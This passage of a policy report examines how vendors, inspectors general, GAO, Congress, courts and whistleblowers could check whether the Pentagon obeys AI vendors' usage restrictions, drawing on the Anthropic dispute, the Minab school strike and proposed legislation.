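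The 59 percent figure measures late paperwork rather than missing weapons, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had stolen or resold the equipment. The report shows that a supplier could fall far behind on a fairly simple task even with a legal right to inspect and a customer that depended on it for survival.

Counting weapons also doesn't reveal how a buyer uses them, because a bomb that is in the right warehouse during an inspection can be dropped in an unlawful airstrike the next day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined American military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen. That support totaled at least $54.6 billion from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. In 2022 the office reported that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any possible unauthorized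 use of American equipment by the two countries.

For the same reason, such inspections are a poor template for checking AI usage restrictions. Physical counts also work because a missile can be in only one place and its owner can fire it only once, so inspectors can tell when one is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and a single authorized copy can carry out any number of forbidden tasks without showing any sign of it.

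In the company cases, the closest equivalent to a count was Microsoft's record of how much storage the ministry used. It was useful because recorded phone calls take up far more space than text. A million prompts of a thousand words each would fill about 6 gigabytes, less than a millionth of the 11,500 terabytes on the Dutch servers. An AI company that charges by the amount of text processed could still notice a sudden increase from one account, but it would not know the reason.

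### Who found the misuse, and whose government it was

| Supplier and customer | Who raised the alarm | What the supplier could inspect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Israel | Journalists with leaked documents | Its own business records | Customer apparently moved the data before losing the service |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty, from victims' phones | Not disclosed | Authorities unlocked another phone before the suspension |
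| NSO and Dubai | NSO and a Citizen Lab researcher, on the same day | The customer's logs, by NSO's account | NSO ended the contract |
| US government and Ukraine | The Pentagon's inspector general, about late counts | Weapons, serial numbers and storage sites | No finding on whether anyone had diverted weapons |

Of the three companies, only NSO is known to have found a publicized abuse without first reading about it or hearing from an outsider. Microsoft had investigated and found nothing before the August article. Once it knew where to look, its own checks worked better, and Globes reports that it then examined how other Israeli units used its services. Outside evidence seems to have been most useful for identifying which customer and which records to check.

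The few publicized cases can't be used to calculate how often supplier checks succeed, because nobody knows how many government customers broke their terms. The public hears about a case only if somebody leaks documents, examines a phone or goes to court. The known cases therefore leave out breaches that nobody discovered and any that a supplier found early and stopped quietly. NSO's unnamed former customers might include several successes of that second kind.

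None of the three companies cut off its own government. Microsoft is American and acted against an Israeli ministry, while Cellebrite and NSO are Israeli and acted against customers abroad. In the closest American examples, the company did not accuse the government of breaking a term. Google let its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven lapse after employees protested in 2018. Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts, was defending terms that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

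A company takes a much bigger risk when it accuses its own government than when it accuses a foreign one. Israel's defense ministry could move its data to Amazon, but it had no power over Microsoft's sales to American agencies and banks. According to Globes, the ministry still wanted to renew its remaining contract with Microsoft, on a smaller scale. The US government has far more power over an American supplier, and it used that power against Anthropic in a disagreement about contract terms.

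## How inspectors general and other government channels compare with vendor checks

Many of the officials who oversee US government agencies can open files that a vendor will never see. But inspectors general, congressional committees and judges normally check an agency's conduct against law and policy, not against the vendor's contract. If the contract forbids something the law allows, these officials may find nothing wrong, and the vendor, which has grounds to object, may never hear of it.

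### How an inspector general works

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from the inside. At the Pentagon and other large agencies, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee. The president can dismiss an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. Most agency heads are not allowed to block an inspector general's audit or investigation.

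Inspectors general have much better access than vendors. A 2026 memorandum from the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, cites the Inspector General Act of 1978 as the office's authority to see personnel and materials "as we determine necessary". A vendor's cleared engineer has to persuade an official of their need to know, whereas an inspector general decides what the office needs to see. The Act also allows subpoenas for documents, so the office could demand usage records from Palantir or a cloud company.

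An inspector general's audit usually examines how well officials run a program, while an investigation examines alleged misconduct by particular people. If an investigation finds evidence of a crime, the inspector general's office can refer it to prosecutors. In both cases the office reports to the head of the agency and to Congress. It can recommend changes, but it cannot order anyone to stop using a model, cancel a contract or punish an official.

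In 2025 the office investigated Hegseth himself for sharing plans for airstrikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Army Times reported that the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat jointly requested the inquiry. The acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, agreed. Good Morning America reported that one of Hegseth's aides later called the review a sham. LaFond's *Signalgate Report Heads to Congress* quotes news reports that Hegseth refused an interview and did not hand over his phone. He did send written answers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign*. In December, about eight months after the request, the office reported that he had violated Pentagon policy, but he kept his job.

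The office therefore had less access in practice than the law gave it. It still published a finding against the head of its own department, and no AI vendor has done anything comparable.

### Limits at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's inspector general has less protection from interference than most. Under 5 U.S.C. 408, the secretary of defense may halt a review that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets if he decides national security requires it. The inspector general must report the halt to committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then send them his reasons.

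A review of whether Claude helped choose targets would involve operational plans, and a review of searches through Americans' data would probably involve intelligence. Hegseth could therefore halt the reviews most relevant to Anthropic's two restrictions. He would have to justify a halt to Congress, but he can refuse a vendor's questions without explaining himself to anyone.

The president's power to dismiss inspectors general is a broader threat. On 24 January 2025, more than a dozen of them received an email ending their appointments "due to changing priorities", according to Garcia (2025), a letter from House Democrats to federal agencies. One was the Pentagon's Robert Storch, whose reinstatement Senator Warren demanded (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Warns Hegseth Against Going After Former Joint Chiefs Chairman General Milley*). In September 2025, in *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana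 Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required notice and reasons. She did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Hegseth also set out to change the office. In a speech that month he promised to end anonymous complaints, arguing that the system let complainers and poor performers hold back good commanders. House Oversight Democrats (2025) quoted experts who called his overhaul "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". A baseless complaint that takes a year to resolve can harm a commander, but an analyst who sees a forbidden search has good reason to want anonymity, particularly if a superior ordered the search.

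The office now has a permanent head again, Platte Moring, but it has drawn complaints from both parties. In June 2026 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who had spent years examining a Pentagon cloud contract, wrote to Moring about a reply from Moring's deputy. Grassley (2026) called the reply "a textbook example of what an Inspector General's office shouldn't do", because he thought the deputy was telling senators they had no business overseeing the department. A committee that relies on the inspector general to check AI use might meet the same resistance.

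### Inspectors' reviews of AI in 2026

The Pentagon's inspector general has reviewed Maven, the system through which Claude reached classified networks. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) opened the review on 9 September 2024 to assess how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. The office issued its report on 10 February 2026, 17 months later and 18 days before the war with Iran began. The report is classified. Its public entry, DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, lists one open recommendation, whose text is also classified. A vendor therefore has no way to know whether the inspectors found something that matters to it.

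On 29 June 2026 the office opened a follow-up on earlier AI recommendations. It covers five reports: the Maven report, a classified report on language software at intelligence agencies, DoD OIG (2024) on how the Pentagon's chief AI office governs and buys AI, and two reports on quantum technology. The office notified several senior officials, including Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The follow-up is meant to check what happened to old recommendations, so it may not examine the AI agreements of 2026.

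In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for something closer to a review of use. They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, seeking unrestricted access for inspectors general to investigate two reported failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). One was the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The other was a military interdiction that commanders called off after Special Operations Command Pacific circulated intelligence that AI may have made up. The senators also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures.

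DoW OIG can take months to act on a request of this kind. Its *Project announcement*, a list of new reviews, includes one on troop deployments inside the United States that it opened on 4 May 2026, 199 days after senators asked for it. At that pace, a review of the AI failures would open in April 2027. The list contained nothing on Minab or the AI contracts as of 24 August, before the senators wrote, but it is incomplete, since it omits the June follow-up.

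None of the published objectives mentions compliance with a vendor's usage policy. An inspector general could examine such compliance, because a well-run department keeps its contracts and breaking them can cost a lot of money, as the 4DD case showed. But a breach of a usage restriction might cost the government very little, so an auditor looking for waste would have less reason to investigate it.

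### An audit of supplier terms at the Air Force

The Defense Department's inspector general has examined how the Air Force manages suppliers' terms. *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (DoD OIG, 2025) covered the rights the Air Force gets to designs and software that contractors develop. If the Air Force has too few rights, it may have to keep hiring the original manufacturer for repairs because nobody else is allowed to use the drawings.

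The auditors chose four of 63 large Air Force programs: a tail kit for the B61-12 nuclear bomb, a rescue helicopter, communications equipment for a tanker aircraft, and an airborne command center. They read the contracts and related planning documents, visited all four program offices in the autumn of 2024, and interviewed the staff. The audit lasted from July 2024 to June 2025.

Only the command center's office could show how it had decided which data it needed. Staff on the tanker program said someone may have considered this in 2011, but they did not have the paperwork. The helicopter's office had handled its review by email and conference call and had no minutes. Staff had since left, and Pentagon guidance did not specifically require the offices to keep these records.

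Three of the four offices had written the rights they planned for into their contracts. The exception was the office for the bomb's tail kit, which wanted a package of technical data it could share with competing repair companies. Its contract for the first phase of development included the necessary rights, but the contracts for the second phase and for production omitted them, possibly by oversight. Budget cuts kept the office from ever buying the package. When later staff tried to challenge the contractor's restrictions on other data, they found it was too late.

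The auditors made two recommendations. One was to require better records, and the Pentagon's acquisition office agreed to do so. The other was to make key staff complete a 21-hour set of courses on intellectual property. The Air Force agreed only with the intent of that recommendation and suggested directing it to someone else. The auditors declined to redirect it, marked it "unresolved" and asked for another answer within 30 days, which was all they had the power to do.

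Inspector general auditors examined whether the Air Force had obtained enough rights from its suppliers. They compared contract clauses across programs and traced a missing right to a particular document, which shows that an inspector general has the skills to check a usage restriction. But they were protecting the customer, and did not examine whether the Air Force had stayed within the rights it had.

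The auditors could have tested one limit that their report describes. "Restricted rights" in software normally allow the government to run it on one computer at a time, much like CiyaSoft's license, but the auditors did not count computers. Auditors checking a usage restriction would also depend on records, as these auditors did. If nobody has to write down why an analyst ran a search, an inspector general may find the prompt but not the reason for it.

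### Congress and the Government Accountability Office

Congress can demand documents, hold hearings, withhold money and change the law. But the majority party generally controls subpoenas. The senators who have pressed hardest to see the AI contracts are Democrats, who were in the minority in 2026, and they have mostly written letters.

In March, Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies to ask how cleared employees could report misuse, whether any contract contained legally enforceable protection against unlawful bulk surveillance, and when a company would accept an unlawful use (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). In July, after asking Hegseth for the military AI contracts, Warren urged seven of the contractors to publish them (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). She had also asked Hegseth whether he planned to change Directive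 3000.09, how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and whether it had offered other companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.

A vendor would ask these questions, and a company could answer some of them. But handing over its contract might annoy the Pentagon or break a confidentiality term, and a letter from one senator does not compel a company to take that risk. Even the full contract would show only what the Pentagon had promised, so Congress would need usage records to learn whether the Pentagon had kept its promise.

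The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more time and expertise than a senator's staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, assesses the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which is meant to keep its AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February. A Senate committee called for the review in 2024, so Congress waited about two years for it.

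The GAO report describes a weak system of internal checks at the Pentagon. The office in charge of the program had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and says the council still has no charter. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during that time that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, on the council and on staffing.

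Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, highlights another part of the report, in which officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its own guidelines closely. This finding concerns Pentagon policy, and whether a project follows that policy does not determine whether it complies with a vendor's terms.

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO recommended that federal agencies collect and apply lessons from past AI purchases. An agency that doesn't may sign another contract with the same ambiguous restriction.

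### Lawyers, weapons reviewers and intelligence overseers

Some officials can object before a forbidden use happens. Military lawyers advise commanders on targets and operations during planning, much earlier than any auditor gets involved. A lawyer can say that a strike would be illegal, though the commander decides. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Office of Senator Peters (2026) complained of further actions affecting military lawyers, and Warner and his colleagues wrote of their "routine sidelining" in operations in Latin America. Replacing or sidelining these lawyers matters because a commander's lawyer is often the only person outside the chain of command who sees a plan in time to object, though the Pentagon argues that the old lawyers were too cautious.

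Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The officials examine the weapon's design and testing, not each later use. The directive probably does not cover a system like Maven when the system suggests targets to people, because it does not fire.

An independent testing office also checks whether weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, saying this would save $300 million a year and improve efficiency, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office's annual reports used to be public, but readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open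 them. A vendor without a card cannot learn from them how its model performed in a weapon.

The Pentagon has intelligence oversight officials who cover surveillance, and staff must report questionable activities to them. These officials apply Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's Manual 5240.01, which govern how its intelligence staff handle information about Americans. Under the manual, information that anyone can buy counts as "publicly available", so searching purchased data is easier to justify than it would be under a ban on mass surveillance. Their offices publish very little about individual cases.

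The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, is more open but covers only how counterterrorism programs affect civil liberties. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its three Democratic members.

All these officials depend on rules that the executive can rewrite. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a framework listing AI uses that national security agencies had to avoid or monitor. According to IANS, the Trump administration revoked the memorandum. After that, an inspector could no longer fault an agency for ignoring it. A contract term is harder to remove, because the government must get the vendor's agreement or end the contract.

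### Courts and whistleblowers

Unlike an inspector general or GAO, a judge can order the government to stop breaking the law. But someone has to bring a case, and people seldom learn that an intelligence agency has searched for information about them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. A vendor that suspects a breach also has trouble proving it, although its contract at least gives it grounds for a claim.

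Whistleblowers can solve that problem for the official channels. A federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, protects employees of defense contractors from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO or some other recipients. A cleared engineer who is not allowed to describe a classified project to the company's chief executive could lawfully describe it to the Pentagon's inspector general through a secure channel.

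The law covers violations of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross waste, and abuse of authority, among other things, but it does not expressly cover the government's breach of a vendor's usage restriction. The engineer could seek protection by arguing that officials abused their authority when they ignored the contract, but that argument is untested. The law also exempts intelligence agencies, so an engineer working for one would have to rely on separate rules.

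### The channels side by side

| Channel | Standard applied | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed | Power to stop | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The contract | Little, unless it hosts the model or has cleared staff on site | Outside government, but wants its business | Seconds with a classifier, otherwise months or never | Only if it runs the model | Its own choice, within secrecy rules |
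| Inspector general | Law, policy and good management | Broad, but the secretary can halt some reviews | President can dismiss | Eight and 17 months in the Signal and Maven reviews | None | Some reports public, others redacted or classified |
| Congressional committees | Law, policy and members' own concerns | Briefings and documents, if the department cooperates | Separate branch, under majority control | Letters in days, answers uncertain | Can withhold money or change the law | High |
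| GAO | Law, policy and good management | Broad, but weaker on intelligence | Works for Congress | About two years for the 2026 AI report | None | Mostly public |
| Military lawyers and intelligence overseers | Law and Pentagon policy | Full for the work they cover | Work for the department | Before or during the work | Can object, but commanders decide | Very low |
| Courts | Law, or the contract if the vendor sues | Limited by secrecy claims | Judges with life tenure in most federal courts | Usually years | Can order an end to unlawful conduct | Mostly public |

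In the earlier example, an analyst searches purchased location records for people who visited certain mosques. We again assume that the search is lawful and that the contract forbids any mass surveillance of Americans.

A military lawyer would probably approve the search. An intelligence overseer might ask why the analyst had chosen mosques, because the Pentagon's rules forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor their religious practice. The overseer would accept a genuine foreign-intelligence purpose, and an inspector general who applied the same rules would find no violation. GAO might criticize the office for not tracking its contract terms if asked to review it. The people on the list would have no obvious claim in court. Congress could ban such searches by law. Until it did, only the vendor would have a clear reason to call this one forbidden, and the vendor would be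 among the least likely to find out about it.

Now suppose that the data consists of Americans' private messages, which the command collected without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires. The use breaks both the law and the contract, so every channel has grounds to act. The overseer must report it, the inspector general can investigate it and refer it to prosecutors, and a contractor's employee who reports it has much stronger legal protection. Anyone who learned that the command had read their messages could sue. The vendor's standard adds little here, but the vendor could still help by noticing the violation first, since a classifier might flag the prompts months before an auditor began a review. If the vendor hosted the model, it might also be able to block further prompts, which none of the auditors can do.

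How much a vendor's check adds to government oversight depends on the contract's wording. Under terms like OpenAI's from February, which mostly repeat existing law, a vendor applies nearly the same standard as an inspector general but has much less access, so its check is useful mainly for its speed. Under Anthropic's flat prohibitions, the vendor would check something no government office is responsible for checking.

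### What each channel had established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Reuters, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026).

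Most of what the public knows comes from journalists. Within two weeks, newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and that the school was on an American target list, perhaps because someone had mistaken it for a military site. Office of Senator Warnock (2026) cites both reports in a letter to the Senate Armed Services Committee and adds that, since at least 2016, the building had been a school and a wall had separated it from the neighboring base. Reuters reported that the officials who prepared the target seemed to have used outdated intelligence.

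The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review. In July a Pentagon official told Reuters only that the investigation was continuing. *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is not a neutral source, but the claim fits the early American reports. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much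 reliance on AI.

Members of Congress asked the right questions early. In March, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked the Pentagon what part AI had played in choosing targets, whether a person reviewed its output, and whether the military had used Maven in connection with the school. On 13 July, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Senate's draft defense bill took the most forceful step and would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied details (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). By late November, neither the letters nor the proposed restriction had produced a public answer about AI.

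The inspector general's May 2026 evaluation, which Crow and Warren cite, covered the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, not the strike. Crow and Warren complain that staff working on the plan had left their posts across the department. GAO's October report covered AI guidance in general.

The vendors had established even less. Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Nobody had publicly shown whether an AI system proposed the school as a target and, if so, which model it used or how carefully a person checked the result. The military's investigators could obtain the targeting records and interview the people who approved the strike, but they had no particular reason to check their findings against Anthropic's terms.

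## Who should do the checking: the arguments and the proposed designs

After the Minab strike, investigators could get the records, but Anthropic was the one with a reason to check them against its terms. One solution is to give vendors more access, and another is to require officials to check whether the agency kept its promises to the vendor. The choice depends partly on whether a private company should be checking a government.

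### The case for vendor checks

Anthropic argues that a developer knows best where its model fails, a point Amodei made to the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. He is probably right, and the Pentagon may have trouble identifying those failures itself. In the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor systems that vendors treat as proprietary. But a developer can share what it knows by testing the model and warning the customer, without monitoring anyone's use of it. The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. People fear AI surveillance largely because a model might do it well, and a developer has no special expertise in how much surveillance a country should accept.

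Anthropic's other main argument is that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) supports this, observing that the most consequential decisions about AI's uses are made in contract negotiations, not legislatures. Binding treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, but no equivalent exists for AI. Opponents can answer that Congress knows agencies buy Americans' data and has chosen not to ban it. That is a fair answer if a company is trying to impose a restriction, but not if its customer has already agreed to it.

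OpenAI argues instead that a promise nobody can verify is weak, a criticism it made of competitors that depend on usage policies alone. Tillipman, who doubts that contracts can govern military AI, thinks technical controls may be able to prevent a forbidden use as it happens, which contract terms cannot. An unverified promise still has some value, since most officials try to keep their contracts and a whistleblower can cite the promise. The vendor also doesn't have to do the verifying itself, just as shareholders rely on an outside auditor instead of reading the company's books.

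Critics of the Pentagon add that official oversight has gaps. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon often hides from Congress even basic information about which AI systems it is adopting and whether their use follows the laws of war. A vendor would fill few of these gaps because it cannot demand documents or question a commander. Congress could fill more of them by strengthening the officials who have those powers.

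These arguments make a good case that somebody should check whether agencies use AI as they promised, but a weaker case that the vendor should do it.

### The case against vendor checks

Elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. Thayer, whose institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business. But he argues that a company cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Altman has accepted much of this argument, telling OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

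Checking records afterwards to see whether an agency kept a promise doesn't give the checker a veto, because the check can't stop an operation. Thayer's objection is much stronger if the vendor can suspend service whenever it believes it has found a breach, because whether an operation continues then depends on how the vendor reads the contract. So the answer to Thayer depends less on who checks the records than on what the vendor may do when a breach is found.

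A vendor also has a conflict of interest, because it would be policing a customer that pays it. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to a related arrangement in the 2025 Pentagon agreements, under which the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. She told The Intercept that the public should rely on independent assessment. She described AI labs taking over judgments with life-or-death consequences as a "subversion of democratic processes".

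Khlaaf was talking about companies that judge their own products. A vendor looking for a breach judges its customer instead, but it may not be neutral either, because reporting a breach could cost it revenue and even expose it to a lawsuit. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* raises the risk of a lawsuit. The proposal, which a former Google DeepMind employee posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*. In that case, a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. No court has held an AI company liable on a similar theory, but a company might regret keeping records that showed its model had helped with an unlawful strike.

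Supporters of vendor checks can reply that companies care about their reputations and their staff. According to Tillipman, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. Such pressure gives a company some reason to look for breaches, but employees can object only to breaches they hear about. A better answer is to take the judgment away from the vendor and use independent assessors, as Khlaaf prefers.

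Secrecy is another problem. A vendor that kept compliance records for many military commands would have to settle which of its staff may read them. It would also hold an unusually valuable collection of secrets in one place, giving foreign governments good reason to plant someone inside the company. The best answer is to leave the records on government systems and have a cleared outsider inspect them there.

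Tillipman's main objection to the current approach, which she calls "regulation by contract", is that contracts are a poor substitute for public law. A statute comes out of public debate, applies to every supplier and stays in force after the officials who negotiated a deal have left. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days of the announcement. When terms differ by supplier, an analyst with access to several models might find that one company forbids a search and another permits it. Defenders of vendor terms can concede all of this and still prefer uneven terms to none while Congress decides. But a signed contract could make legislation seem less urgent.

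Finally, the buyer can pick a vendor that makes no such demands. Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors, and the Pentagon took only about seven months to replace Claude. Vendors could agree to insist on the same terms, but competitors that jointly refuse a customer's terms risk an antitrust case. I see no good reply to this objection that relies on vendors alone.

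 A rule that covers every supplier would answer it, whether Congress passes the rule or the Pentagon writes it into its standard contracts.

### Seven designs compared

A design for checking compliance has to specify who sees how the agency uses the model, how independent that person is, and whether the vendor gains any control over operations. It also has to protect secrets and set some consequence for a finding of noncompliance.

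| Design | Who sees the use | Independence | Vendor's control over operations | Protection of secrets | After a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor audit right | Vendor's cleared staff | Outside government, but paid by it | None, unless the vendor may suspend service | Weak | Contract claim or suspension |
| Agency records open to the inspector general | Agency, then inspector general | Inside the department, with legal protection | None | Strong | Recommendation and report to Congress |
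| Cleared outside auditor | Auditor | Depends on who appoints and pays | None | Fairly strong | Whatever the contract provides |
| Notice of specified uses | Recipients see categories, not individual uses | High if Congress receives it | None | Strong | Questions, hearings or legislation |
| Vendor referral to the inspector general | Inspector general | Inside the department, with legal protection | None | Strong | Recommendation and a reply to the vendor |
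| Limits in statute | The department, unless Congress names someone else | Low if the department certifies itself | None | Strong | Legal duty to stop |
| Review body inside the company | Monitoring staff and a few cleared members | Appointed by the company | Considerable if it can suspend service | Moderate | Advice that executives can override |

### Audits and records

Under the Alignment Forum framework, the vendor has a right to audit a government customer, and it suspends its AI service within 15 days if the customer obstructs its monitoring, staff access or audits. This gives the customer a strong reason to cooperate, but it also means that a dispute about access can lead to a loss of service, which is close to what Michael warned about in his memorandum on Anthropic. An audit right without the power to suspend would alarm the Pentagon less, but the company's staff would still be reading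 military work.

Keeping the records inside the government avoids that problem, and the idea has support in both parties. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require logs good enough for oversight and investigation before the Pentagon puts a "high-consequence" AI application into operation. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), known as the HALO Act, would require weapon systems to record target selection data, decision logic and what their operators did. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar requirement in its draft defense bill.

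Neither senator's bill mentions vendors' terms or gives the inspector general a specific role in reading these records. The following design, which adds both, is this report's own. The agency would give the inspector general a copy of each usage restriction it had accepted, and users would write a sentence explaining any search in a sensitive category. A contract could require the agency to keep the records but probably could not require the inspector general to review them, because that office chooses its own work. Congress would have to require a regular review.

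The customer might also alter its records, as the destruction of evidence in the 4DD case shows. A fairly cheap safeguard, also this report's own suggestion, is for the agency to send the vendor a daily hash of the log. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The vendor could not read the log from the hash, but an inspector could later check the log against it to detect tampering. The hash would not reveal any search the agency never logged.

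An outside auditor with a security clearance would be more independent than the agency and less threatening to it than the vendor. The framework proposes a neutral auditor whom both sides accept, but it does not settle who pays the auditor or who can dismiss them. An auditor who hopes for more Pentagon work has much the same conflict of interest as a vendor. A fixed term and a fee paid in advance would reduce that conflict. The contract or an official would also have to establish the auditor's need to know.

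The auditor could protect secrets by telling the vendor only whether the agency had complied. The framework suggests a similar arrangement for cleared company employees, who would read the classified details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary. It treats these summaries as the company's own work, outside the government's classification authority. That is doubtful, because rewriting classified information in a new document does not make it unclassified, and even the fact that a command used a model for a certain purpose might be secret.

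### Notices and referrals

Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using a category of high-consequence AI in operations. The categories include support for lethal targeting and certain analysis of people in the United States. The notice would describe the mission, testing and safeguards, and identify the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after the first use.

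The committees would learn that the Pentagon planned to analyze Americans' data with AI, but not that an analyst had run a particular search. They could at least ask questions before the work began. The vendor would not receive this notice, though the framework would require an agency to give it a narrower one before sharing the vendor's model with another agency. Another suggestion, original to this report, is that a contract could give the vendor a quarterly count of uses in each sensitive category, so that it could notice a sudden increase without learning about any operation.

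Gillibrand's bill would also require developers of the most significant models to report certain problems to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. They would have 72 hours to report thefts, foreign infiltration, supply-chain compromises and tampering with training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior. The secretary would have to notify Congress within seven days of receiving a report. The list does not include a government user's breach of the vendor's terms, so a vendor that discovered a forbidden search would gain no clear channel for reporting it.

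The House Armed Services Committee drafted a separate program to report, track and fix AI incidents, and the Senate committee proposed a repository for system failures and near misses. Engineers could learn from both, but a surveillance search that works perfectly is not a system failure, so neither would necessarily record it.

None of these proposals gives a vendor a formal right to refer a suspected breach to the inspector general, so this design is original analysis. Anyone can already send an inspector general a complaint. A contract clause could bar the Pentagon from treating a referral as grounds for ending the contract or excluding the company. Congress could set a deadline for a reply, which might be only "breach", "no breach" or "not investigated". The vendor would gain no control over the operation, but it could refer its concerns instead of asking an integrator informal questions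 of the kind Michael took as hostility.

A secretary who distrusted the vendor might still find other grounds for excluding it, and a contract clause might not restrain his powers under the supply-chain statutes. Protection written into law would be stronger. The HALO Act comes closest, because it would let everyone who develops, deploys or uses military AI report concerns to oversight officials. But it would protect only individuals, and its confidentiality does not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant misconduct by the person reporting, but read literally, the exception could expose people who report the most serious abuses.

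### Limits written into statute

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. The Senate bills show how much difference a law's wording would make, and the earlier example of a mosque search using purchased location records is a useful test of that wording.

Gillibrand's bill would probably forbid the search. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track a US citizen or permanent resident inside the country, or to analyze that person's associations and movements. The ban would apply regardless of how many people were involved, so nobody would have to define "mass" surveillance. An exception covers counterintelligence against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people, facilities or operations, but a general search for a foreign agent might not qualify. The bill also forbids using AI solely because of activity the First Amendment protects,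 such as worship.

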